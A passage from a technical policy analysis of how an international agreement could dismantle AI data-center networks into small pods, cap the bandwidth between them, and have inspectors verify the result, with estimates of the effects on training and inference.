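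These assumptions make the limit look less effective than it could be, though. The token rate is high, and faster chips would shorten the ten-second training step, raising the bandwidth that training needs. Sending each token as two bytes is also wasteful. Scher and Thiergart think compression could bring it below one bit per token, which seems optimistic. At four bits per token, R1 would need 360 KB/s, and a limit at that level would slow the distributed run about 37-fold.

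An agreement could also accept somewhat slower inference. With the same compression, the original 1 Mb/s would still allow a 72-chip pod about 3,500 tokens per second per chip, over ten times the rate in the Llama example. Operators running the fastest services would have to spread their users over more pods.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default limit between 1 and 10 Mb/s and would let operators negotiate a higher one if they can show they need it. At 10 Mb/s, the distributed version of the Llama run would take only about ten times as long. That delay would still be serious for a company racing its competitors, but a determined government might accept it, especially if it had many pods.

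Tailored limits make sense because some kinds of work depend on the network much more than others. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) modelled how recorded training and inference jobs would perform on faster and slower networks, with up to 4,096 chips. In some ranges a slower network made little difference, while in others performance fell sharply, and these ranges varied widely between jobs. Regulators could use the same approach to find the network speed below which each permitted service's performance starts to fall, instead of deriving one limit from a single model.

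### The July 2026 experiment

On July 30, 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin published their test of training and inference traffic. The test used two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which had four A100 chips in total and shared a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link.

For the forbidden activity, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 across all four chips, then a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. For the permitted activity, they ran three models, which answered text prompts, made images and made five-second videos. The training runs transferred 2 to 3 GB/s, while text inference averaged about 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. Video needed less because each clip took so long to compute that the server rarely had anything to send.

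The training figure is somewhat high for a comparison with the Llama calculation because Sarbakysh and Moskvin split the weights across both servers, so each step had to send weights as well as gradients over the link. Plain data parallelism would have sent less data, but still far more than inference.

A small program on each server recorded the traffic every 15 seconds. It was set to raise an alarm if the rate stayed above 1 MB/s or if more than 2 GB crossed the link within an hour.

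#### The run with DiLoCo

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then repeated the Llama training with DiLoCo, synchronizing the two servers only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s whenever the servers synchronized. Those bursts were still thousands of times higher than text inference traffic, and they triggered the alarm.

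This mainly tested whether the monitoring would notice the DiLoCo run, which used the link at full speed. Dismantling has to prevent the run or slow it enough to make it pointless, and the traffic totals give a rough idea of how well a fixed limit would have done that.

At 1 MB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would have taken about four months to cross the link, and the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would have taken 28 hours. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary run lasted about an hour and a half without a limit, so 1 MB/s would have slowed the DiLoCo version roughly twentyfold. At Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s, which is eight times stricter, the DiLoCo run's data would have taken about nine days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend 1 MB/s as a hard limit because it would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time, which holds for ordinary training but is less convincing for DiLoCo.

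Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that the operator could easily falsify their software's readings, because it runs on the operator's own machines. A slow cable doesn't have this weakness, because its speed doesn't depend on anyone's report. They mention a separate 2026 prototype by Amodo that comes closer to prevention by using a dedicated network processor to limit a server tray's bandwidth.

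#### What four chips can't show

The models in the test fit on one or two chips, whereas large services spread a model over dozens of chips in several servers. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a real pod behaves. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also left out features of commercial inference such as the KV cache and tried only a basic version of DiLoCo.

The image result is the hardest to scale up. Its peak of 700 KB/s came from a cluster of only four chips. A pod of 128 chips generating images at the same rate per chip would send at least 22 MB/s. This is far below the 131 GB/s of ordinary training but above the 13.1 MB/s for distributed training in the Llama calculation, so there might be no traffic limit that permits image generation and still blocks distributed training.

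Better image compression would reduce the problem but might not solve it. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and placing the pods that handle larger files under extra oversight. They also suggest that pods could accept images but output only text. This would work well with a strict limit on outgoing data, but people would lose some current services.

### What one pod can train in a year

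A pod can train a model on its own, however low the bandwidth between pods. The computing it can do in a year is its number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that peak achieved in training, times the number of seconds in a year. A share of 40 percent is reasonable for a well-run training job.

DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* gives the H100's peak as 989 teraFLOP per second at 16-bit precision, or 989 trillion operations. For 128 H100s:

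128 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By the same arithmetic, the Llama run took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 newer chips that Nvidia says acts as a single giant chip. The company lists its peak speed as 360,000 teraFLOP per second, which appears to include the speedup from sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications and that developers rarely use in pre-training. Without sparsity, the research firm SemiAnalysis gives 2,500 teraFLOP per second for each chip, or 180,000 for the rack, half Nvidia's figure. One rack can do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. The later GB300 rack has the same listed 16-bit speed, so its yearly total is the same.

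Google's chips give a very different result because Google builds much larger pods. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* lists 8,960 chips per pod at 459 teraFLOP per second each, which comes to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. At that rate, a pod could repeat the Llama run in about eight months. Google's system can use at most 6,144 of those chips for a single job over the pod's own fast links, and those 6,144 chips could repeat the run in about eleven months.

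The newer chip is even faster. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, a pod has 9,216 chips, each capable of 2,307 teraFLOP per second. One pod could repeat the Llama run in about six weeks.

| Unit left intact | Chips | Training in one year | Time to repeat the Llama run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 pod | 128 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 years |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 years |
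| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 months |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 weeks |

These figures are for training in 16-bit arithmetic. All the chips in the table except the v5p can run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so training in 8-bit could cut the times by up to half.

Google announced a still larger pod in April 2026. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat puts a TPU 8t pod of 9,600 chips at 121 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is a million teraFLOP) and calls it nearly three times as powerful as the previous generation. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, notes that the figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which doesn't suit every part of the work. A pod of the previous generation, Ironwood, reaches about 42.5 exaFLOP per second at 8-bit precision, so the threefold gain seems to come from comparing two different precisions. The table omits the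 new chip for lack of a 16-bit figure.

### Pods built as one machine

An agreement that left every manufacturer's pods intact would stop large training runs on Nvidia hardware but allow them on Google's. Fewer than five of Google's Ironwood pods match the computing capacity of the example site's 100,000 H100s. Even if all the links between those pods were cut, each pod could pre-train a large model alone. The agreement therefore has to set its own maximum pod size and require operators to divide anything larger.

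Google's pods divide naturally into the cubes of 64 chips they are built from. Each v5p cube fills one rack. Copper cables connect the chips inside a cube, while optical fibers and optical switches connect the cubes to each other. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes. Without the optical links, each cube could do about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in a year, slightly more than a pod of 128 H100s.

Leaving the optical switches in place and configuring them to keep the cubes apart would be a weak measure. These switches are designed to let the operator rearrange the connections, and according to Vahdat they can route around failures without human help. An operator could presumably rejoin the cubes just as easily, so the switches or the fibers must be removed.

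The cubes can also communicate over the ordinary data-center network. Each Ironwood chip has 100 Gb/s of bandwidth to that network, or 800 GB/s per cube. This is again about six times what ordinary training of Llama needs, so the state would have to remove or slow down that network as well.

#### The cost to inference

Cutting pods down to 64 or 128 chips may make inference more expensive. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token may need weights that sit on different chips. SemiAnalysis explains that the NVL72 serves such models well because it can spread the experts over dozens of chips without using the slower network outside the rack. Google's TPU 8i, a chip designed mainly for inference, has even larger pods of up to 1,152 chips (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The layout reduces the number of hops between chips, which Gupta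 and Mugazambi say improves latency by up to 50 percent for communication-heavy work.

If an agreement allowed pods of that size for inference, it would lose much of its protection. A group of 1,024 chips as fast as Ironwood could repeat the Llama run in about 13 months.

Smaller pods can still run large models, but more slowly and less efficiently. An Ironwood cube has about 12 TB of memory, roughly nine times what DeepSeek-R1's weights take up at 16-bit precision. How much speed and efficiency today's biggest models would lose is still unknown, and this is the most important missing figure for choosing a pod size.

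#### A limit in computing capacity

Setting the limit in H100-equivalents would treat different manufacturers alike. A chip count is a poor measure because 64 Ironwood chips can do more computation than 128 H100s. An NVL72 rack comes to about 182 H100-equivalents and an Ironwood cube to about 149. A maximum of 200 would leave both intact, so technicians would not have to take apart the connections inside a rack. A single pod at that maximum would take about 13 years to repeat the Llama run.

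That maximum would suit the hardware of 2025 and early 2026, but manufacturers keep making racks more powerful. A future rack twice as fast as the NVL72 would exceed the limit on its own. The state would then have to either divide the rack by disabling some of its internal links or raise the limit, which would halve the time a single pod needs for a forbidden run.

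## Removing the equipment and checking that it stays removed

Once states have agreed on a pod size and a limit on traffic between pods, someone has to dismantle the network at each site, and other states will want to confirm that it stays dismantled. The closest thing to a published procedure is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, released in November 2025. Its detailed rules cover registering, moving and destroying AI chips, but most would also work for switches and cables.

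### Declaring the site and taking stock

Under the draft, each state has 120 days to submit a register of its AI clusters and must update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and their interconnect. A dismantling agreement would need more detail on the network, such as a wiring diagram showing which switch each server plugs into. START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, set a precedent by having the United States and the Soviet Union give each other coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic arms.

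States can declare all their sites at once or start with the largest. Starting with the largest suits dismantling, because those sites have the biggest networks, and intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. But a staged start gives states more opportunities to hide chips before their turn comes, according to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

The next step is to inventory the equipment. The example site would have hundreds of leaf switches, dozens of spine switches and, if each chip has its own network card, 100,000 cards and at least as many cables. Many of the cables are optical fibers, which need an optical module at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back.

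Inspectors can count everything or check a sample. Scher and Thiergart suggest sampling for chips, with inspectors confirming that a random selection of them are at their registered locations. Sampling is a good way to find large losses. If 1 percent of the servers were missing, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

Counting every unit makes more sense for switches, since there are only hundreds and a single switch can connect many pods. Cables are too numerous and cheap to track individually, so inspectors would do better to record which ports are in use and what each connects to.

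### Disconnecting the pods

The operator's own technicians could do the work while inspectors watch, or the inspecting side could send its own team. Local technicians know the site and are less likely to damage a working pod. The operator would also worry about theft and sabotage if foreign technicians handled its servers. In MIRI's draft, domestic authorities collect the chips and inspectors from other states accompany them, which seems the right arrangement here too.

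The technicians could unplug the cables between pods or take the equipment out of the building. Unplugging is quick and cheap, but it leaves everything the operator needs to reconnect the pods in the same room. If the technicians remove the spine switches, fibers and optical modules, the operator has to bring in new ones, and inspectors could notice the delivery.

Some of the network has to stay, because the sixteen servers in a pod reach each other through network cards and switches. Any switch shared by two pods would connect them, so technicians would have to rewire the site so that each remaining switch serves only one pod. Nvidia's GB200 racks would be easier, because the 72 chips in a rack already connect to each other inside the rack, and technicians could remove most of the network outside it.

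Each pod also needs a slow link for prompts and answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 Mb/s and note that standard Ethernet typically carries at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times as much. Even a fully dismantled site therefore needs a device that slows each pod's link and that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to monitor the supply of approved networking equipment so that nobody can alter it to run faster.

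### Destroying, exporting or storing the parts

Past arms control treaties have required states to destroy weapons and the facilities that produce them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships its parties had to scrap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

A dismantling agreement could copy the procedure that MIRI's draft sets out for destroying chips. The operator destroys them by an approved method, inspectors oversee the work, and a certificate records the result. Nobody may salvage or resell components without permission. A broken chip counts as working until its destruction is certified, so an operator can't take hardware off the register just by reporting it as faulty.

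The draft doesn't require states to destroy working chips. Its commentary says that destroying them would lengthen breakout time, the time a state needs to restore its capacity and complete a forbidden project. But it also says that monitoring is feasible and that the extra time probably wouldn't be worth losing the use of all AI chips. That objection is much weaker for switches, because the network between the example site's pods is worth at most about $1 billion, and destroying it after technicians have removed it wouldn't impair inference any further.

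Owners can still buy replacements for destroyed equipment, so destruction achieves little unless the agreement also controls new purchases. It may also be expensive for governments. The draft's commentary suggests that the United States could centralize chips by using its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment. Owners of switches would presumably expect compensation too.

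Exporting the parts would recover some of their value, and a state that wanted them back would need another country's cooperation. But a foreign buyer could use them to build its own cluster, so export is reasonable only if the receiving state accepts the same limits and lets inspectors track the equipment. The draft's rule for moving chips would suit these exports well. It requires a state to give at least 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors observe the transfer.

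Storage under seal is the easiest option to reverse, which is both an advantage and a weakness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience with this method and has more than 23,000 seals installed at nuclear facilities, as well as over 1,400 surveillance cameras. A seal shows that someone has opened a container but doesn't stop them, so a state that openly leaves the agreement can break the seals and rebuild with the stored parts. Storing the parts in a third country would prevent this, as long as the host refused to return them.

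Whether to store or destroy the equipment should depend on how long the agreement is meant to last. For a pause of a year or two, storage is reasonable because most of the equipment would still be useful afterwards. For an agreement lasting decades, destruction is better. If switches lost value at the yearly rate Cottier and colleagues assumed for AI hardware, they would be worth about 4 percent of their original price after ten years in storage. The owner would gain almost nothing from keeping them, while other states would have to make sure the whole time that they weren't reinstalled.

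### Inspecting without seeing the code

Scher and Thiergart rely on random inspections, security cameras and control of the equipment supply to check that the network stays dismantled. None of these requires access to an operator's algorithms, weights or data. The amount of data a pod can exchange depends on its physical connections, which inspectors can examine without knowing what the chips are computing. If the connections are too slow for gradients, inspectors have little need to know whether the operator is trying to send any.

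Other ways of checking chips require much more access. Inspectors could try to tell training from inference by measuring how much power the chips draw or how they use their memory. Scher and Thiergart think a capable state could probably disguise one as the other. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code to record what permitted work looks like, and again whenever the operator introduces a new type of work. To protect the operator's secrets, the inspectors might have to live on site and have little contact with their home country for a while.

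Physical inspection still reveals the number and type of chips and the building's layout. That may be too much to reveal about a military site, so Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities.

#### How many pods to check

A large forbidden run is easier for inspectors to find because it needs many pods. For example, 100 pods would contain 12,800 chips, enough to repeat the Llama run in two and a half months. Joining them would take at least 99 links, with at least one at every pod. If inspectors thoroughly examined 25 of the example site's 780 pods, chosen at random, they would have about a 97 percent chance of examining at least one of the 100.

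A small team could cover a large site if it visited every few weeks and could recognize an unauthorized link. Cameras would have to cover the time between visits, since an operator could otherwise install a link after one visit and remove it before the next.

Repairs make it harder to check that the equipment stays removed. At the failure rate Meta recorded, the example site would have around fifty interruptions a day if all its chips were running. Not all of them would require a technician to open a server or replace a cable, but those that did would be too many for an inspector to attend. The operator could instead keep spare parts in a controlled store, where inspectors count what goes out and what comes back.

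Inspectors could also watch the gates. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile production sites. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they could not enter the plant. At a dismantled cluster, incoming shipments would matter more than outgoing ones. Network parts are much smaller than missiles, so gate checks could only supplement cameras and inspections inside.

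A permanent team at the largest sites would not be unusual. American regulators already station two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

#### Problems that remain

Physical checks work only if inspectors know every route by which data can leave a pod. Scher and Thiergart warn that even 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed run, so disconnecting the main cables isn't enough. They suggest putting each pod inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The example site would need 780 of these cages. Scher and Thiergart expect such problems to be solvable but haven't tested a solution, and they say extra physical security could be expensive.

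The supply of networking equipment is also harder to control than the supply of chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Networking equipment comes from more manufacturers, and ordinary data centers need it too. States could probably track the fastest switches and optical modules, but they could not feasibly track every device faster than 1 Mb/s.

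Even if inspectors found every link, better methods of distributed training could make the agreed limit too loose, and a state could expel the inspectors and rebuild.

### Software monitors and hardware limiters

States could leave the fast network in place and monitor its traffic instead of removing equipment. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this in their July 2026 experiment, but they call their software "trivially spoofable" because the operator runs it.

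Under an agreement, the inspecting side would supply the monitoring program, and the operator would install it and send back regular reports. The operator would have to vouch that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has changed the readings. Special security hardware could provide stronger evidence than the operator's word.

Removing the network makes the second assurance largely unnecessary, but inspectors still need the first, because they have to be sure they have found every link. Finding every link is difficult in software too. The program in the experiment covered the main Ethernet connection and the links inside each server, but a complete one would also need to cover every other network card and the networks that staff use to manage the machines.

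Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install a simple software monitor or limiter in a couple of person-weeks, without buying equipment. A company could do this voluntarily before any treaty existed. That makes software useful for building confidence within one country, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement between rival states.

Hardware limiters, such as Amodo's 2026 prototype, are a compromise between the two because they leave the network in place but cap its speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the prototype's success strengthens the case for interconnect limits, but they don't report how well the prototype resists tampering, which matters most for a treaty.

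Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, have also built prototypes of network taps. A tap intercepts data so that inspectors can log prompts and answers and rerun some of the work on other chips to see whether the results match. This could reveal much more than a bandwidth limit, such as which model an operator is running. But the inspecting side would then handle sensitive data, which is the problem Scher and Thiergart wanted to avoid.

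None of this hardware seems ready for an international agreement. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology. Its tasks would include setting up hardware testbeds and coordinating construction of a fully verifiable data center. States could start removing switches before any of that exists, though they would still need a trusted limiter for each pod's remaining link. The limiter only has to handle a slow link, so it should be much easier to build and inspect than a device that manages a fast network.

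### Gathering the chips or letting them scatter

Once the network is removed, owners can leave the chips where they are but have less reason to keep them together. Keeping pods in the same building has little benefit if they can't exchange data, and an owner might prefer to move some to places with cheaper electricity. If all 780 pods from the example site went to different buildings, inspectors would have to visit 780 places instead of one. For comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide.

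Small groups of chips are also hard to find from outside. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. Around 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and more than 80 percent of data-center power goes to non-AI work. They conclude that states should track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding the buildings. They also favor moving chips into fewer sites, where the owners could still use them remotely.

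#### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft makes this kind of gathering a central obligation. It also bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models.

The Llama run used more than 30 times the computation the draft allows, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times the limit. The draft sets the ban this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms keep improving, which lets developers achieve more with the same number of operations.

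To enforce the limits, states would have to register every "covered chip cluster" and keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. In the original version, a covered cluster was any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on a task together, or if the links between their servers have a combined speed above 25 Gb/s, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center.

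The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. The draft assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips that achieve half their peak speed, which comes to about 989 trillion operations per second for each H100:

- Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.
- They reach 10²² FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 63 million seconds, or two years.

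An unregistered group could therefore easily do a small run but would need a long time to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own that many.

#### The memory criterion

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) added a second test, which covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing capacity is below the limit.

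The new memory limit addresses distributed training across many small, unregistered groups of chips. The original definition already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one such group, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. Computing capacity alone was also an incomplete measure because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. The new limit reduces how many of these chips one unregistered group can contain.

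MIRI estimates that under the new test, a secret frontier-scale run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many groups. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

#### Whether dismantling fits the draft

A dismantled site would still be a covered cluster, because cutting the links between its pods leaves them in the same place. Pods moved to separate buildings would still have to be registered, since a pod of 128 H100s is eight times the registration limit. Splitting the pods into groups of 16 to avoid registration would violate the draft, which forbids states to break up clusters for that purpose or to spread their chips over so many locations that monitoring becomes infeasible.

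Dismantling clusters into 128-chip pods blocks training runs as large as Llama's but can't enforce MIRI's ban, because on the draft's assumptions one pod could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. The draft therefore relies on monitoring how chips are used and allows bandwidth limits as one of several tools. If inspectors can't confirm that the use is permitted, the draft requires the chips to be switched off.

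Smaller clusters take longer to break the ban but are also harder to find, as the draft's own estimates show.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

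A single 128-chip pod is near the bottom of this range. If owners scattered their pods, inspectors would have to look for one of the hardest kinds of site to find, instead of the easiest.

The sensible solution is to combine the two measures by cutting the links but keeping the pods at declared sites. Pods side by side are easier to reconnect than pods in different towns. But inspectors would have a good chance of seeing a reconnection at a site they already watch, whereas they might never learn of chips that disappeared during a move. A dismantling agreement should therefore include a transfer rule like MIRI's, even if it doesn't otherwise limit where chips can go.

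### Chips and sites that nobody has declared

Dismantling has no effect on a cluster that inspectors don't know about. According to the draft's estimate, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is as many as the entire example site contains.

To find missing chips, inspectors can compare the register with sales records from chip and server companies, examine unusual electricity use, and interview people who build and maintain data centers. The draft would also let states demand challenge inspections of sites they suspect, and it would protect whistleblowers. Inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with regular international flights to any declared cluster within 12 hours.

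MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a large distributed operation could stay secret. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of small groups of chips, and any of those technicians could report the operation. This argument is persuasive for an operation of that size but weaker for smaller projects that employ fewer people.

Tracking network equipment would give inspectors another source of evidence. An undeclared cluster needs fast switches and optical modules as well as chips, so unexplained purchases could point to a site missing from chip records. Equipment removed from declared sites would serve such a cluster just as well. If states store or export it, they have to keep track of it for as long as it works, which is another reason to destroy it.

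## What the remaining chips can still do

A state that cuts the links between pods instead of closing the site expects the pods to serve users about as well as before. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this for text services. But chips that can run models can also do the kinds of training that consist largely of running models, and the use of such training has grown quickly since 2024.

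### How operators serve a large model

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a gate picks a few of them for each token. *ELDR* (2026) explains that this lets developers add weights without adding much computation per token. Operators spread the experts over many chips, which send each token's data to the right experts and then collect the results. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on one of its own models, this exchange is the main traffic between chips during serving. It needs the fast links inside a pod, which the measure leaves in place.

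Serving also has two stages with different needs. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and their speed depends mainly on how fast they read from memory. Many operators therefore use separate groups of chips for the two stages. Each group holds a full copy of the model, and the prefill group sends the decode group its KV cache, the stored intermediate results from processing the prompt.

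The prefill and decode groups together can be larger than a 128-chip pod. *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites a DeepSeek-V3 unit that uses 32 chips for prefill and 320 for decode, or 352 in total. It also cites a deployment of Kimi-K2, another large Chinese model, on 128 chips. If DeepSeek-V3 ran efficiently only on 352 chips, cutting the site into smaller pods would be expensive for its users.

### Throughput in smaller groups

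The available tests suggest that smaller groups of chips work well. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a 96-H100 setup intended to match the performance of DeepSeek's own system. Each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens per second in prefill or generated 22,300 output tokens per second in decode. The setup would fit in a 128-chip pod with 32 chips to spare.

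A pod with eight servers reading and eight writing at those speeds would produce about 15 billion tokens per day. DeepSeek's whole service produced 168 billion in 24 hours, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). About eleven pods could have matched that at benchmark speeds. DeepSeek would have needed more because real traffic is more uneven than a benchmark, but the example site has 780 pods, so it could still serve a great many users after being dismantled.

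Lou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Prorsa*, spread the experts of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, over groups of 16, 32 or 64 chips. For prompts of 8,000 tokens, groups of 16 processed 46 percent more prompt tokens per server than groups of 64. For decode, groups of 32 were best at most lengths, but the best and worst sizes differed by less than 10 percent.

*Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) offers an explanation. In prefill, spreading the experts more thinly makes it more likely that some chips get too much work while others wait. In decode, a larger group leaves each chip with fewer weights to read at every step and more memory for the KV cache.

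Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights doesn't need a very large group of chips to run. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports tests on Nvidia's H20, a much slower chip than the H100. At two busy settings, groups of 16 chips produced 4 to 20 percent more output per chip than groups of 32, though not at every setting. The larger groups could hold twice as many long conversations per chip.

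Small groups are also more reliable. *ExpertPlex* notes that one failed chip can stall a whole serving unit, and LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) cites the smaller impact of a fault as one reason for using only 16 chips for decode.

The best evidence on larger groups comes from Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each chip handled 3.8 times as much prefill and 4.8 times as much decode as an H100. Part of this gain came from lower-precision arithmetic. At more traditional precision, each chip handled about 2.8 times as much prefill and 3.3 times as much decode as in the 96-chip H100 test. Each GB200 chip can do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the larger group, faster memory and newer software together added roughly 10 to 30 percent.

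All of these tests used models with published weights. The largest closed models might lose more than the tests suggest, since Google builds pods of up to 1,152 chips for inference and presumably expects some benefit from them.

### Keeping stored context inside the pod

The KV cache is much larger than the text it comes from. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast eight H200 chips produce this cache. For prompts of 32,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5 produced about 60 Gb/s. Models with newer hybrid designs, which keep a full KV cache in only some of their layers, produced between 2.6 and 8.3 Gb/s. Even the lowest rate is thousands of times higher than a limit of 1 Mb/s, so both stages of a request have to run in the same pod.

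This would rule out some efficient arrangements. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes sending long prompts to a separate cluster of faster chips, possibly in another city. Using measured speeds, it estimates a throughput gain of about 15 percent at equal cost. The link between the clusters would carry 13 Gb/s on average, over a hundred times what the distributed version of the Llama run would need, so an agreement couldn't allow this arrangement without also allowing distributed training.

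Moving a conversation's KV cache to another pod would also be slow, but the operator could send the text instead. The paper's trillion-weight model produces about 735 MB of cache for 32,000 tokens, which would take 98 minutes to cross a 1 Mb/s link. Eight H200s can recompute that cache from the text in under two seconds.

Recomputing everything would take much more compute, though. In DeepSeek's 24 hours of traffic, 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens came from stored context. Without it, DeepSeek would have had to do about 2.3 times as much prefill. An operator could avoid most of this extra prefill by giving each pod its own storage and sending returning users to the pod they used before.

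### Services that would slow down or stop

A strict bandwidth limit could hurt text services more than a small pod size would. At LMSYS's speeds and 17 bits per token, the pod with eight servers reading and eight writing would take in about 7 Mb/s of text and send out about 3 Mb/s. A 10 Mb/s limit wouldn't slow it, but a 1 Mb/s limit would cut its reading speed to about a seventh unless the operator compressed the text.

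Very large models would still run if they fit in a pod's memory. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes, which would hold ten trillion weights at 8-bit precision but leave no room for users' conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far smaller than this. Some closed models may come closer, but their developers generally don't publish model sizes.

The remaining chips could also still process long contexts. In LMSYS's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 32 chips processed a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds. A single eight-chip server could hold only one conversation of that length, while two servers working together could hold four. Serving such long contexts is expensive because they take up so much memory, but that is already true at an intact site.

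The limits would restrict image and video services most. A compressed image of 200 kilobytes takes 1.6 seconds to leave a pod at 1 Mb/s, so the pod could send fewer than 40 per minute. At 10 Mb/s, it could send about six per second. The pod could send short video clips slowly, but live video would be impractical at the stricter limit because it often needs several megabits per second for one viewer. Operators would have to run these services in specially monitored pods or stop offering them.

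### Spreading the chips over smaller sites

The chips can stay in place if a state cuts only the network. If it removed the power or cooling instead, or if owners chose to disperse their pods, the example site's 100,000 chips would need new sites. The figures below are based on 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Chips at each site | Sites needed | Power per site | Time for one site to repeat the Llama run |
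|---|---|---|---|
| 128, one pod | About 780 | 0.2 MW | 21 years |
| 352, the DeepSeek-V3 serving unit | About 285 | 0.5 MW | 7.6 years |
| 1,024, eight pods | About 98 | 1.5 MW | 2.6 years |
| 5,000 | 20 | 7.5 MW | 6 months |
| 6,700 | 15 | 10 MW | 5 months |

The last column assumes that each site has a fast internal network. All of these sites could serve the models in LMSYS's tests, so owners have little need for sites of even one megawatt to run inference efficiently, although small sites probably cost more per chip to staff and maintain. By contrast, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts. An agreement that relied on power limits could set them far below 10 megawatts without making the models in these tests unusable, but inspectors would then have hundreds of sites to watch.

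### Training that consists mostly of inference

In reinforcement learning, engineers call the model's scored attempts rollouts. Producing rollouts is inference, and the developer then uses the scores to update the weights. For models that use tools over many turns, rollouts can take up to 70 percent of each training round, according to Lou and colleagues. They tested their system for speeding up rollouts with models including DeepSeek-V3.2 on 128 chips, the number in one pod.

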